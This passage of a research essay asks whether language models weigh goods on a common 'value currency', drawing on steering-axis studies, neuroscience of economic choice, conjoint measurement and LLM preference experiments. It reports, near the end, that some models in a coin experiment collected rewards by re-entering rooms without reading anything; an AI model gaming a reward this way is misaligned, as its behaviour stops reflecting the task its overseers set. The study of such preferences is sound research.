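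The maze involved choices, and the vectors came from moves that led to particular tiles, so they could reflect action values there. But the best and worst tiles establish only the direction of the scale. If readings rose in proportion to reward, an ordinary step at −0.1 should fall about a third of the way from the punished tile at −10 to the rewarded tile at 20. The activations for path tiles lay between those for the punished and rewarded tiles, but the three groups formed a triangle more than a line.

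Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) came closer to a direct test in *The Value Axis*, using a related axis in the model Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the player has worked out the criterion, expected success should be higher after the dash than before it. The value axis is the difference between the model's average activations for the text before the dash and the text after it.

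On competition mathematics problems, pushing the model up this axis made it backtrack less and answer "yes" more often when asked whether its solution would turn out correct. The same push made it answer "yes" less often when asked whether the solution was *incorrect*, so a simple tendency to say "yes" can't explain the result. The Valence-Assent Axis still needs to be tested with a reversed question like this.

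Jiang and colleagues then trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one arbitrary word each, such as "accordion", when picking from a short list. The copies picked their word 88 percent of the time, up from 27 percent. When they placed each option in the model's own reply and read the value axis, the preferred word had the highest reading 36.2 percent of the time, up from 21 percent. The preference also affected unrelated work. When 20 of the copies had to use their preferred word in variable names, they wrote code with fewer comments. The model also writes fewer comments when it is pushed up the axis.

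The axis generalised from a guessing game to mathematics, word preferences and code, and it had causal effects, but it did not work as a common scale for comparing options. In ten of the copies, the researchers read the axis at the preferred word in the user's list, before the model replied. Training barely changed how often that word ranked highest, from 19.3 to 20.2 percent. In the original model, they then steered only the tokens of one option in the list. Steering in either direction along the value axis did not make the model choose that option more often. The model chose it most often, about 38 percent of the time, with almost no steering.

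A second direction from the same conversations did affect choices. The *boundary axis* is the contrast between the paragraph written just after the first positive feedback and the one written just before it. Adding it to an option's tokens raised the selection rate from 37.7 to 44.1 percent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it encodes a general sense of how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn approval, while the value axis tracks the model's confidence in its own course. That makes the boundary axis the better candidate for a currency. But the options were single words with no quantities attached, and adding the axis could have raised the selection rate just by making a word like "accordion" seem more likely to earn approval.

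This shows that a direction can transfer widely and steer behaviour without setting the worth of options. Whether the functional welfare axis sets that worth remains open, because related axes can differ on this point, as the value and boundary axes do.

There is also some evidence on whether such directions track amounts. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) examined a valence direction in settings where the model learns of a good or bad event some turns before it happens. The direction separated good events from bad ones as soon as they were announced. In Qwen3-4B, the gap between them then grew by 0.15 standard deviations as the event drew nearer, roughly as expected if the model discounted more distant rewards. But before any further training, the direction added little information about how much reward was still to come, falling short of the study's 10 percent criterion. A value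 currency has to carry information about amounts, because more of a good should usually be worth more.

### Whether transfer still makes a currency more likely

A defender of the currency reading can accept all of this and still argue that transfer makes a currency more probable, even if it doesn't prove one. A direction found on one task should usually work on another if the model has a currency that covers both, and transfer is less likely if it has none.

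The reply is correct, and the rule for updating probabilities gives the size of the effect. With T for the observation of transfer,

odds of a currency after T = odds before T × P(T | currency) / P(T | no currency)

The fraction at the end is the *likelihood ratio*. When it equals 1, the observation gives no evidence either way. The ratio depends on what "no currency" includes, so it helps to list two alternatives separately. All the percentages below are invented for illustration.

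| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of transfer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals for each task | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Shared concept or assent, no currency | 30% | 90% | 53% |
| Value currency | 20% | 95% | 37% |

The probability of a currency has nearly doubled, almost entirely because separate signals have become much less probable. That change also raises the probability of a shared concept. The likelihood ratio between a currency and a shared concept is only 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so a researcher who had already ruled out separate signals would go from 40 to 41 percent for a currency.

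The ratio is close to 1 if transfer would be expected from a shared concept alone, and work on word meanings suggests that it would be. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built 32 axes in two Llama models from pairs of opposites, such as beautiful and ugly or soft and hard, and compared them with ratings of 360 words by 1,750 people. If the axes had been unrelated, any three components would have explained about 9 percent of their variation. The top three explained more than 45 percent in the smaller model and more than 33 percent in the larger one, and the leading component corresponded to good versus bad.

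Steering followed this geometry. Kozlowski and Boutyline changed the activations only at the tokens for the word that the model was rating. A push along one axis also moved the model's ratings on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the axes. In their illustration, steering the model to rate a piano as more beautiful also makes it rate the piano as softer. This happens because the model has learned the overlap in how people use these words, and it doesn't show that the model trades beauty against softness. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) found a similar structure, with similar side effects from steering, in token embeddings, which exist before the model processes any text.

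The ratio isn't exactly 1, because shared concepts don't always transfer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a truth direction can fall to chance accuracy when the model has to count over a list of more than two items, and that adding instructions to the prompt changes how well the direction transfers. Truth is about as shared as a concept can be, so a 90 percent chance that a shared concept transfers may be too high for distant tasks. But the same obstacles could also stop a currency probe from transferring, which would lower both probabilities.

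Many weak transfer results add up to less than the defender might hope, because they are far from independent. Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would multiply to about 1.7 and raise the probability of a currency from 40 to 53 percent. But once a good–bad direction has worked on headlines, word choices and policy statements, a shared concept alone makes it almost certain to work on film reviews too, so the ratio for that result is even closer to 1. The same applies to decoders that transfer between brain-imaging tasks and probes that transfer between personas.

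Very broad transfer can be evidence against a currency. A strong response to the order of letters would be somewhat surprising if the Valence-Assent Axis were a scale for weighing goods, but expected if the axis signaled assent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of seeing this response is 30 percent if the axis is a currency and 90 percent if it signals assent. The likelihood ratio is then one third, which lowers a 40 percent probability of a currency to about 18 percent.

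Transfer is strong evidence for a currency only if what carries over is an amount. Suppose a researcher fits a direction using only choices between different numbers of meals, measures the model's activations for tutoring along that direction, and correctly predicts how many hours of tutoring the model would accept in place of 300 meals. If the direction only marked both meals and tutoring as good, there would be little reason to expect the prediction to succeed. If the chance of success were 60 percent with a currency and 5 percent without one, the likelihood ratio would be 12, and a success would raise the same 40 percent prior probability of a currency to 89 percent.

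## What a common scale of value requires

A reading taken from meals can predict a trade against tutoring only if equal readings mean equal worth for both goods. A measure with this property, whatever the kinds of good, is a *common scale*. More exactly, let an offer be a quantity of some good, and let m be a measure that assigns a number to every offer. Then m is a common scale for a chooser if, apart from any response bias, the following holds for all offers x and y:

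m(x) = m(y) when the chooser takes each half the time

m(x) > m(y) when the chooser takes x more often than y

Without the second line, a measure stuck at 5 for every offer would qualify.

Suppose a language model chooses between hours of tutoring, textbooks and meals for a charity. It treats 1 hour as worth 2 textbooks, and 1 textbook as worth 3 meals. If the model has a common scale on which worth is proportional to quantity, 1 hour must be worth 6 meals. If a meal has a value of 1 on that scale, a textbook has a value of 3 and an hour of tutoring has a value of 6.

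### Measuring an exchange rate

Neuroscientists find exchange rates in animals by varying the quantities on offer. In experiments by Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, a monkey chose between two juices about 400 times per session. Coloured squares showed each offer, with the colour standing for the juice and the number of squares for the amount. The researchers used the following model to measure the effects of electrical stimulation, but it can describe any choice between two goods in varying amounts:

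P(choose B) = Φ(a0 + a1 log(qB/qA))

Here qA and qB are the quantities of the two goods, log is the natural logarithm, and a0 and a1 are numbers fitted to the choices. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and gives one half at 0.

At the indifference point the probability is one half, so the expression inside Φ must be 0. If ρ is the ratio qB/qA at that point, then

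a0 + a1 log ρ = 0

log ρ = −a0/a1

ρ = exp(−a0/a1)

This ρ is the exchange rate, the number of units of B that are worth one unit of A. For tutoring against textbooks, ρ is 2.

The other fitted number, a1, is the *steepness*. It sets how quickly the choices swing from A to B as the ratio changes. Two models can have the same exchange rate and very different steepness:

| Textbooks offered per hour of tutoring | Chance of textbooks, a1 = 4 | Chance of textbooks, a1 = 1 |
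|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 24% |
| 1.5 | 12% | 39% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 95% | 66% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 76% |

One way to arrive at the formula is to suppose that the chooser compares log qB with log(ρ·qA), and that random noise with a standard deviation of σ disturbs the comparison. The chance of choosing B is then

Φ([log qB − log(ρ·qA)] / σ)

This is the same model with a1 = 1/σ, so the steepness of the curve is the inverse of choice variability. A noisy chooser has a shallow curve, but its exchange rate can be as definite as a consistent chooser's.

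*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* uses a logistic curve in place of Φ, which makes the log-odds of B over A equal to a0 + a1 log(qB/qA). This version suits language models because the gap between two output logits, divided by the temperature, gives the same log-odds. Halving the temperature doubles both a0 and the steepness a1, but the exchange rate ρ stays the same because it depends only on a0/a1. A difference in temperature therefore can't explain why a model's exchange rate differs between two prompts.

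Both versions assume that only the ratio of the quantities matters, so choosing between 10 hours and 30 textbooks is as hard as choosing between 1 hour and 3 textbooks. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* also fits a model based on differences, which applies Φ to a0·qA + a1·qB. In that model the exchange rate is −a0/a1, and the choice between 10 hours and 30 textbooks is ten times as far from indifference as the choice between 1 and 3.

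Response bias can distort the exchange rate unless the fitted choice model includes it. Ballesta and colleagues showed the two juices one after the other, so they added a term a2 to the expression when A came first and subtracted it when B came first. A positive a2 favours whichever offer comes second. Choices are then evenly split at a ratio of ρ·exp(−a2/a1) when A is first and ρ·exp(a2/a1) when B is first. Suppose a language model values an hour of tutoring (A) at two textbooks (B), so ρ is 2, and a2 is 0.8. If the steepness a1 is 4, the two ratios are 1.6 and 2.4 textbooks per hour, but if it is 1, they are 0.9 and 4.5. A researcher who always listed tutoring first would wrongly conclude that the noisier model, with a steepness of 1, values a textbook above an hour of tutoring.

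### The consistency rule for three goods

If a unit of each good has a fixed worth v on a common scale, the exchange rate between two goods is the ratio of their worths. Multiplying the rate for A against B by the rate for B against C cancels the worth of B:

ρ_AB × ρ_BC = (v_A/v_B) × (v_B/v_C) = v_A/v_C = ρ_AC

For the charity model, 2 × 3 = 6. A researcher can measure all three rates separately and check whether they fit together.

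Now suppose the model keeps the first two rates but gives up an hour of tutoring for only 4 meals. Each pair still has a definite exchange rate, and the model still responds sensibly to quantity. But the three rates don't fit, and with the right quantities the choices go round in a circle:

| Offer | Ratio | Exchange rate | Usual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours or 5 textbooks | 1.67 textbooks per hour | 2 | 3 hours |
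| 5 textbooks or 14 meals | 2.8 meals per textbook | 3 | 5 textbooks |
| 3 hours or 14 meals | 4.67 meals per hour | 4 | 14 meals |

A common scale would have to put 3 hours above 5 textbooks, 5 textbooks above 14 meals, and 14 meals above 3 hours, which no three numbers can do. If noise, response bias and changes in the model's preferences between tests can't explain this cycle, it rules out every scale that gives each offer one fixed value.

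A model could compare two amounts every time it chose and still give an option a different amount depending on the alternative. A reading of 6 in one menu would then not mean the same as a reading of 6 in another. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, note that choices can form a circle (A over B, B over C, and C over A) if the value of A is high when the alternative is B and low when it is C. In the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, just above the eyes, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, found neurons whose response to a juice did not depend on which other juice was on offer. Choices based on such values can't form a circle. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that people with damage to this region made circular choices between foods more often than matched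 controls.

A failure of the multiplication rule is weaker evidence against a common scale than a circle is, because the rule assumes that worth rises in proportion to quantity. Suppose the first 3 meals count for 1 unit each and every further meal for half a unit. One textbook, at 3 units, trades for 3 meals. One hour, at 6 units, trades for 9 meals instead of the 6 the rule predicts, even though the model has a common scale. The researcher can avoid this error by matching quantities along the chain. One hour trades for 2 textbooks, and 2 textbooks trade for 9 meals, so 1 hour should trade for 9 meals, which it does.

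Addessi, Mancini and colleagues (2008), in *Preference Transitivity and Symbolic Representation in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, applied the multiplication rule to five capuchins choosing between foods. In one session, a Cheerio was worth 0.9 pieces of dried pineapple, and a piece of pineapple was worth 2.4 Rice Krispies. The rule predicts 2.16 Rice Krispies per Cheerio, and the measured rate was 2.2. The rates were consistent with the rule in 23 of the 24 sessions in which the researchers could measure all three. A session counted as consistent if the mismatch was not statistically significant, which is a lenient standard when the rates are uncertain.

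The capuchins then chose between tokens that they could exchange for the foods. In 13 of 25 sessions, the researchers could not measure at least one rate because the animal always took the same token. One capuchin valued token A at 2.8 of token B, and token B at 4.3 of token C, so A should have been worth about 12 of C. The capuchin always chose A over C, but the largest offer was six C tokens. This is only weak evidence for the rule, since any rate above six would have produced the same result. In all 12 remaining sessions, the rates followed the rule.

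But the exchange rates depended on the format, and the preferred food was worth more of the other food when the animals chose between tokens than when they chose between the foods themselves. The rates were consistent within each format, so a researcher who tested only one would have missed the difference. A language model could likewise have one consistent set of rates when the prompt lists items in a table and another when it describes them in a story. Tests can also compare rates over time. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* applied the same rule to rates from different days and found that rats choosing between types of food pellet were consistent across days.

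### What tradeoffs leave open

Exchange rates show which offers are equal in worth, but not by how much one offer exceeds another. *Additive conjoint measurement*, which Gérard Debreu developed in 1960 and Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed independently in 1964, makes this precise. Narens and Luce (1986) describe the dispute behind the theory in *Measurement*. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, but sensations can't be combined this way. In 1940, most members of a British scientific commission therefore concluded that fundamental measurement in psychology was impossible. Conjoint measurement needs no such operation. It starts from an ordering of things that vary in two respects, such as an animal's preferences among amounts of food after various delays, and derives numbers from the tradeoffs between those two respects.

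For the charity model, the two respects are the kind of good and the quantity. One of the theory's main requirements, the *Thomsen condition*, says that terms common to two equalities must cancel:

3 hours are worth 6 textbooks

1 textbook is worth 3 meals

so 1 hour is worth 6 meals

The textbooks and the quantity 3 both cancel, so neither appears in the last line. The multiplication rule for exchange rates is thus a case of the Thomsen condition. The theory also requires a consistent ordering and *independence*. Independence means that if an hour is worth more than a textbook, then 10 hours are worth more than 10 textbooks. One of the theory's technical requirements is that each factor have enough levels to match offers closely. Three kinds of good are too few to meet this requirement fully. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* examines how far a finite set of comparisons determines the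 numbers.

When the requirements hold, a researcher can write the worth of an offer as a number for the kind of good times a number for the quantity. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is why the theory is called additive and why the choice model uses log(qB/qA). According to Luce and Narens (1983), two sets of numbers whose products give the same ordering can differ by a positive factor and a positive power.

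The factor only sets the unit, such as whether a meal counts as 1 and an hour as 6, or a meal as one sixth and an hour as 1. The power matters more because it changes the ratios between readings. If the researcher squares every reading, 1 hour and 6 meals both go from 6 to 36, so the indifference points don't move. But 2 hours go from 12 to 144, which makes them four times as valuable as 1 hour instead of twice as valuable. Choices between single goods therefore can't establish the sizes that Sripada's definition of a currency requires.

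The same freedom exists in physics. Narens and Luce give the example of mass, which depends on a substance's volume and density. Squaring both volume and density would give the same ordering by mass. Physicists set the power to 1 because they can also measure volume by combining volumes.

Combining goods can also fix the power for a chooser. Suppose a researcher offers the model 1 hour plus 1 textbook and finds how many meals it would take instead. If the original readings add up, the answer is 6 + 3 = 9 meals. If the squared readings add up, the bundle's squared reading is 36 + 9 = 45, and the answer is √45, or about 6.7 meals. This works only if neither good changes the worth of the other. An hour of tutoring may well be worth more to a child who has a textbook, so the researcher should pick goods without such a link or measure its effect.

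A different way to choose a unit comes from Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, whose subject is the comparison of wellbeing between people. With the meal as the unit, the utility function u must satisfy

u(x plus t meals) = u(x) + t

for every option x. The meal can serve as a unit only if adding the same number of meals to both options never reverses a preference. If the charity model prefers an hour to a textbook, but prefers the textbook once both come with 100 meals, the researcher has to find another unit. A suitable unit fixes the utility function except for an added constant.

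That constant sets the zero point, and the choices don't determine it. A reading of 0 along a value direction therefore need not mean that the model regards an offer as worthless or neutral. When the worths of separate goods add up, each good can have its own constant, as long as all of them share the unit. But a researcher who fits a separate constant b for each kind of good can always make a probe give 1 hour and 6 meals the same reading, so that match is not evidence that the goods share a scale. To test for a common scale, the probe should use the same weights and the same constant for every good, and its readings should also agree at other indifference points, such as 5 hours and 30 meals.

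### Two conditions for a currency

An internal quantity is a value currency if it meets two conditions.

1. **Equality.** Its readings are equal whenever the chooser is indifferent between two offers, whatever kinds of good they contain, and higher for the preferred offer otherwise.
2. **Control.** Those readings determine the choice. If something changes the reading for one offer and leaves everything else alone, the choice changes as the new readings imply.

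The equality condition applies the definition of a common scale to a quantity inside the chooser. The control condition is about cause and effect. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

A network that predicts market prices from descriptions is a useful test of the definition. Suppose it gives $12 for an hour of tutoring, $6 for a textbook and $2 for a meal. These estimates put unlike goods on one scale and satisfy the multiplication rule exactly, but the network doesn't choose anything.

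The case is harder if the price estimator is part of the charity model. If the model chooses by the rule "food comes before schooling", the estimates are still a common scale of price but fail the equality condition, because the model will choose 1 meal over 1 hour of schooling. The model's exchange rates might instead happen to match market prices, perhaps because it learned both from the same text about how people spend money. The price estimates would then be equal at every indifference point and predict every choice, even if a separate part of the model made the choices without using them.

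A researcher could separate price from worth by telling the model that textbooks now cost $12 in the shops, although the charity still gets its textbooks as donations. The price reading for a textbook should double. If the model still treats an hour as worth 2 textbooks, the price reading doesn't determine its choices. If the exchange rate changes, the result is less clear, because the model may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better textbook.

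Brains may contain value signals of this kind too. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai propose that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex compute the value of a good whenever it is relevant to behaviour, even when the animal has no choice to make. *Representations of Value in the Brain* points out that neural systems are often active in tasks that don't depend on them. Neurons in the hippocampus, for example, respond to an animal's location even in tasks the animal can do without a working hippocampus.

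Some recordings come closer to a currency. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, had monkeys choose between bundles of two juices. One signal predicted the choices and did not differ between bundles with different mixtures that the animals liked equally. This is good evidence of equality for mixtures of two juices, but like the price readings, the signal might predict choices without controlling them.

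A table of pairwise rules is the opposite case. It might contain three entries:

- Tutoring or textbooks: take the textbooks if there are more than 2 per hour.
- Textbooks or meals: take the meals if there are more than 3 per textbook.
- Tutoring or meals: take the meals if there are more than 4 per hour.

These rules determine a choice between any two of the goods and take quantity into account, so they are far more flexible than "food comes before schooling". But the table contains no amount for an hour, a textbook or a meal, so the equality condition cannot be applied. Its entries produce the circular choices described earlier, which the multiplication rule would detect.

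If the last entry were 6 instead of 4, however, the choices would be consistent. An economist could assign 6, 3 and 1 to the goods and predict every choice the table produced. The system would have an ultimate currency, in Spurrett's sense, but no proximal one. This is a counterexample to a strong reading of the argument's third premise, that only a value currency predicts orderly tradeoffs. A currency with fixed amounts requires orderly tradeoffs between three goods, but such tradeoffs don't prove that the chooser has such a currency.

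Consistent exchange rates are stronger evidence of a common scale when there are more goods. For n goods, a table of separate tradeoffs needs n(n − 1)/2 entries, one for each pair, while a common scale with proportional worth needs only n − 1 exchange rates. For 10 goods, that is 45 entries against 9 rates. If all 45 measured rates are consistent, the 9 rates between one good and each of the others predict the remaining 36. This would be a remarkable coincidence if the table's entries arose separately, but not if training copied them from consistent choices, such as those of people or of another model with a currency.

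Testing a new good is more informative than testing more of the old ones. Suppose a model treats an unfamiliar reading lamp as worth 4 meals and an hour of tutoring as worth 6. A common scale then predicts that 3 lamps are worth 2 hours of tutoring, since both are worth 12 meals, while a table with no entry for lamps and tutoring makes no prediction. But a model could also reach this answer by chaining its rules through meals, so even if it succeeds, the researcher would still need to look for the amounts of value inside the model and change them.

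### Goods that keep their identity

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls uses the word "currency" differently. In *The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* (2021), he argues that the brain represents rewards on a common scale but not in a common currency. He reasons that an animal needs a common scale to compare food with warmth. But once it has chosen, it also has to know which reward it is after, because getting food and getting warm require different actions. If the brain converted both into a general reward value and kept nothing else, the animal would know how much the better option was worth but not how to get it.

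Research on appetite supports the claim that values stay attached to particular goods. In an experiment that Rolls describes, people drank tomato juice until they had had enough. The response to tomato juice in their orbitofrontal cortex fell to zero, while the response to chocolate milk did not. When they filled up on chocolate milk instead, the pattern reversed. A signal that tracked only the total reward received could not have differed between the two drinks in this way.

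Goods can keep their identity in a value currency as defined at the start. In the charity model, the 6 units for an hour of tutoring must stay linked to tutoring, or the model could compare its options but not buy the one it preferred. Similarly, if Rolls's specific rewards are on a common scale and their readings determine choices, they form a value currency in this sense. Rolls would not call them one because he thinks a currency must be anonymous, like money, which the equality and control conditions don't require. In both vocabularies, a common scale is a narrower idea, since it makes goods comparable whether or not anything compares them.

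Rolls's evidence for a common scale is less direct. In a brain-imaging study, a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced the same range of activity in the orbitofrontal cortex. But two signals can cover the same range without being on a common scale. Suppose the charity model sees offers of up to 3 hours and up to 3 meals, and a signal for each good rises from 0 to 1 as its quantity rises from zero to the maximum. The signal would be 1 for both 3 hours and 3 meals, even though the hours are worth six times as much.

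Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe cells in the orbitofrontal cortex that adjust to the setting, using the same range of firing rates for small values in one setting and large values in another. Among cells that respond to the value of one juice, the range of activity did not depend on whether the animal preferred that juice. Equal firing in cells for two different juices therefore need not mean that the animal values the amounts equally. Later stages could correct for this, for example by giving more weight to the cells for the preferred juice, and the amounts would be on a common scale only after that correction. A researcher who looked for equal firing before the correction would wrongly conclude that the animal had no common scale.

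## Exchange rates in language models' choices

If a model weighs different kinds of goods on a common scale, its choices should switch at definite quantities, and its exchange rates should be consistent with one another. Researchers can test for both without looking inside the model.

*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models in a game where they picked 1, 2 or 3, scored that many points, and had the goal of maximising their points. In one version, picking 3 also brought a moment of pain, rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". A model could avoid the pain by giving up one point. In another version, picking 2 brought pleasure. Each model played 50 times at each level. When the game involved no pain or pleasure, all nine always picked 3.

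When the pain was described in numbers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the third point at low levels of pain and mostly gave it up at high levels. GPT-4o mini clearly switched only for pleasure described in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every level, which Keeling and colleagues attribute to safety training or similar controls.

The models' choices also depended on how the pain was described. Llama 3.1 405B picked option 3 less often as the pain number rose, but it prioritized points when the pain was described in words. When the pain was "excruciating", Claude 3 Opus picked option 1 in 46 of 50 runs. No scale that gives points positive value can explain that choice, because option 2 was just as painless and earned more points.

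These models are now at least two years old, but the game's design would limit the conclusions for any model. Avoiding the pain always meant giving up only the third point, so a rule such as "avoid pain above level 5" would produce the same switch as a common scale. If a model used a common scale, raising the reward for option 3 to 10 points should also make it accept more pain before switching. The game also never required a choice between avoiding pain and gaining pleasure, so there is no third exchange rate to check against the other two.

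### Fitting a utility to each outcome

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) covered far more goods. The researchers wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked about each pair ten times in each order to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other.

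They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model, in which the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with a variance σ². The chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the juice experiments. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 1.9, the kayak has a mean of 0.5, and both variances are 0.5. The model should then choose the fall in poverty 92 percent of the time. There are 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, so the researchers asked about only some of them, favouring pairs with similar utilities and few earlier comparisons.

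More capable models made more coherent choices. A chooser that flipped a coin for each pair would make circular choices in a quarter of all triples of outcomes. The largest models did so in less than 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

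The low rate of circles is a weaker result than it seems, because the outcomes range from a gift of $10 to an asteroid that devastates the Earth. A model with only a rough sense of good and bad could order many triples of such outcomes consistently. Circles are most likely among offers of nearly equal worth, such as 3 hours of tutoring, 5 textbooks and 14 meals.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. Lotteries matter because a researcher could square every utility and still fit the choices between single, certain goods. If $100 has a utility of 10 and nothing has a utility of 0, the lottery should have a utility of 5. Squaring gives 100, 0 and 25, but the average of 100 and 0 is 50. As Buchanan and Foster note, expected utility leaves open only the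 choice of unit and zero point.

### From utilities to exchange rates

For goods that come in amounts, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utility of N units of good X:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Here b_X is the utility of one unit, and a_X sets how fast utility rises with quantity. The exchange rate comes from the quantities at which two curves reach the same height. If both goods have the same slope a,

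a ln(N_X) + b_X = a ln(N_Y) + b_Y

N_X / N_Y = exp[(b_Y − b_X) / a]

The researchers used curves like these to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for 1 in Japan. If the two curves have the same slope a, one life in Japan has a higher utility than one in the United States by a·ln(10), or about 2.3a.

The strength of this preference depends on the slope, a. Suppose a is 0.5 and every outcome has a variance of 1. The utility gap is then 1.15, and GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over one American 79 percent of the time. If a is 0.1, the gap is 0.23 and GPT-4o would make that choice only 56 percent of the time, but the exchange rate is still 10 to 1. These slopes are invented, but on any such curve, a slight preference produces a large exchange rate when utility barely rises with quantity.

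Zhou and Ackerman's replication, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities for seven newer models, with separate fits for religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fits predicted 94.4 percent of new choices on average and 88.9 percent in the worst case. Within a group, utility rose almost perfectly with the number of lives saved.

The newer models' choices were therefore also coherent, but the models did not share a ranking of religions. In the original study, GPT-4o traded about 10 Christian lives for 1 atheist life. Of the newer models, three ranked saving 1,000 atheists highest, two ranked saving 1,000 Hindus highest, one ranked saving 1,000 Christians highest, and one ranked saving 1,000 Jews highest.

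Zhou and Ackerman did not calculate exchange rates, but their utilities show how fragile such rates can be. For Qwen3.6-Plus, saving 1 human has a utility of 2.15, saving 1 cockroach −2.49 and saving 60 cockroaches −1.94. A logarithmic curve through the two cockroach values reaches 2.15 at about 10¹⁵ cockroaches. Including the value for 2 cockroaches (−2.13) in the fit raises the estimate to nearly 10¹⁸. Both rates are extrapolations rather than indifference points, because there is no published value for more than 60 cockroaches.

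Exchange rates from fitted curves also always satisfy the multiplication rule. Each good has one curve, so the rates for A against B and B against C imply the rate for A against C. Evidence that the rates are consistent must therefore come from the raw choices. The best-known rates compare lives with lives, which is a weaker test of a common scale than comparing lives with money or schooling.

One experiment in *Utility Engineering* did estimate indifference points directly. Models chose between $1,000 now and sums from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and the researchers estimated the delayed sum each model treated as equal to $1,000 now. GPT-4o discounted delayed money steeply at first and then more gradually, as people tend to. The main analysis left out models whose choices gave no consistent discount curve.

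### Indifference and the format of the question

When GPT-4o had to choose between a car and $3,000, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference by always picking "A". Averaging the two orders counts this habit as a 50 percent preference for each option, which made the fitted utilities markedly more accurate in a wide range of models.

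That is good evidence that response bias matters most when offers are close. But a model might also answer "A" because it can't compare a car with $3,000. A model that is indifferent between them should take the money once the sum rises to, say, $3,100, while one that can't compare them might keep answering "A" over a wide range of sums. The example doesn't include sums close enough to $3,000 to distinguish these explanations.

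Some models choose by position much more generally. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) excluded a DeepSeek model from one comparison because its answers were fixed to one position. Averaging over both orders would make such a model look indifferent to everything. In the remaining eight models, translating 18 dilemmas into English changed the choice probabilities by about 0.20 on average and reversed between two and six choices per model. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across seven languages. Both results can be true, because a correlation over hundreds of outcomes can stay high even when close choices flip, and exchange rates depend on those close choices.

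The most direct challenge to the country rates came from Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries from the original analysis. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer every time.

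Khan and colleagues conclude that the question format largely produces such preferences. The neutral answer could also be a trained habit of refusing to rank nationalities, which hides a real preference that appears only in a forced choice. A test with unequal numbers could separate these explanations. Suppose GPT-4o could save 1 person in Japan, save 5 in the United States or answer "No preference". It should save the five if it valued all lives equally, and the one if it used the 10-to-1 rate. If it only avoided ranking nationalities, it might still answer "No preference".

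Khan and colleagues also had five models judge pairs of cover letters, rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Some prompts asked the models to compare the two letters, and others to rate each letter separately. The two methods gave significantly different preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. If a model used the same fixed value for each letter in both tasks, the preferences should agree, apart from differences in how it used the rating scales.

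### Coins, prizes and effort

Answering "A" or "B" has no consequences for a model, so several studies have compared stated preferences with behaviour. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three Claude models what they would like to discuss. They then let each model explore four virtual rooms of letters, one each for its favourite topics, coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Claude Opus 4 chose 42 percent of its letters from the room with its favourite topics and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 55 percent, compared with 25 percent for an even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose 26 percent, so its behaviour barely reflected its stated interests.

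The researchers then added coins. In one condition, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the criticism room cost 2. In another, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20. Either way, choosing the favourite room over the criticism room left the model 18 coins worse off. If coins had a fixed worth, both conditions should have shifted its choices equally.

The models' choices differed between the two conditions. Sonnet 4 read an average of 3.8 favourite letters and 3.6 critical ones when rooms cost coins, but 2.5 and 4.6 when rooms paid coins. The other two models also read relatively more criticism when rooms paid. The models began with 200 coins when rooms cost coins and none when rooms paid, so a common scale could still explain the difference if coins are worth less to a model that already has many. Confusion is at least as likely an explanation. The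 researchers never explained what the coins were for, Opus 4 often misjudged its balance, and some models collected rewards by re-entering a room without reading anything. The experiment also can't locate an indifference point, because it used only one set of prices per condition.

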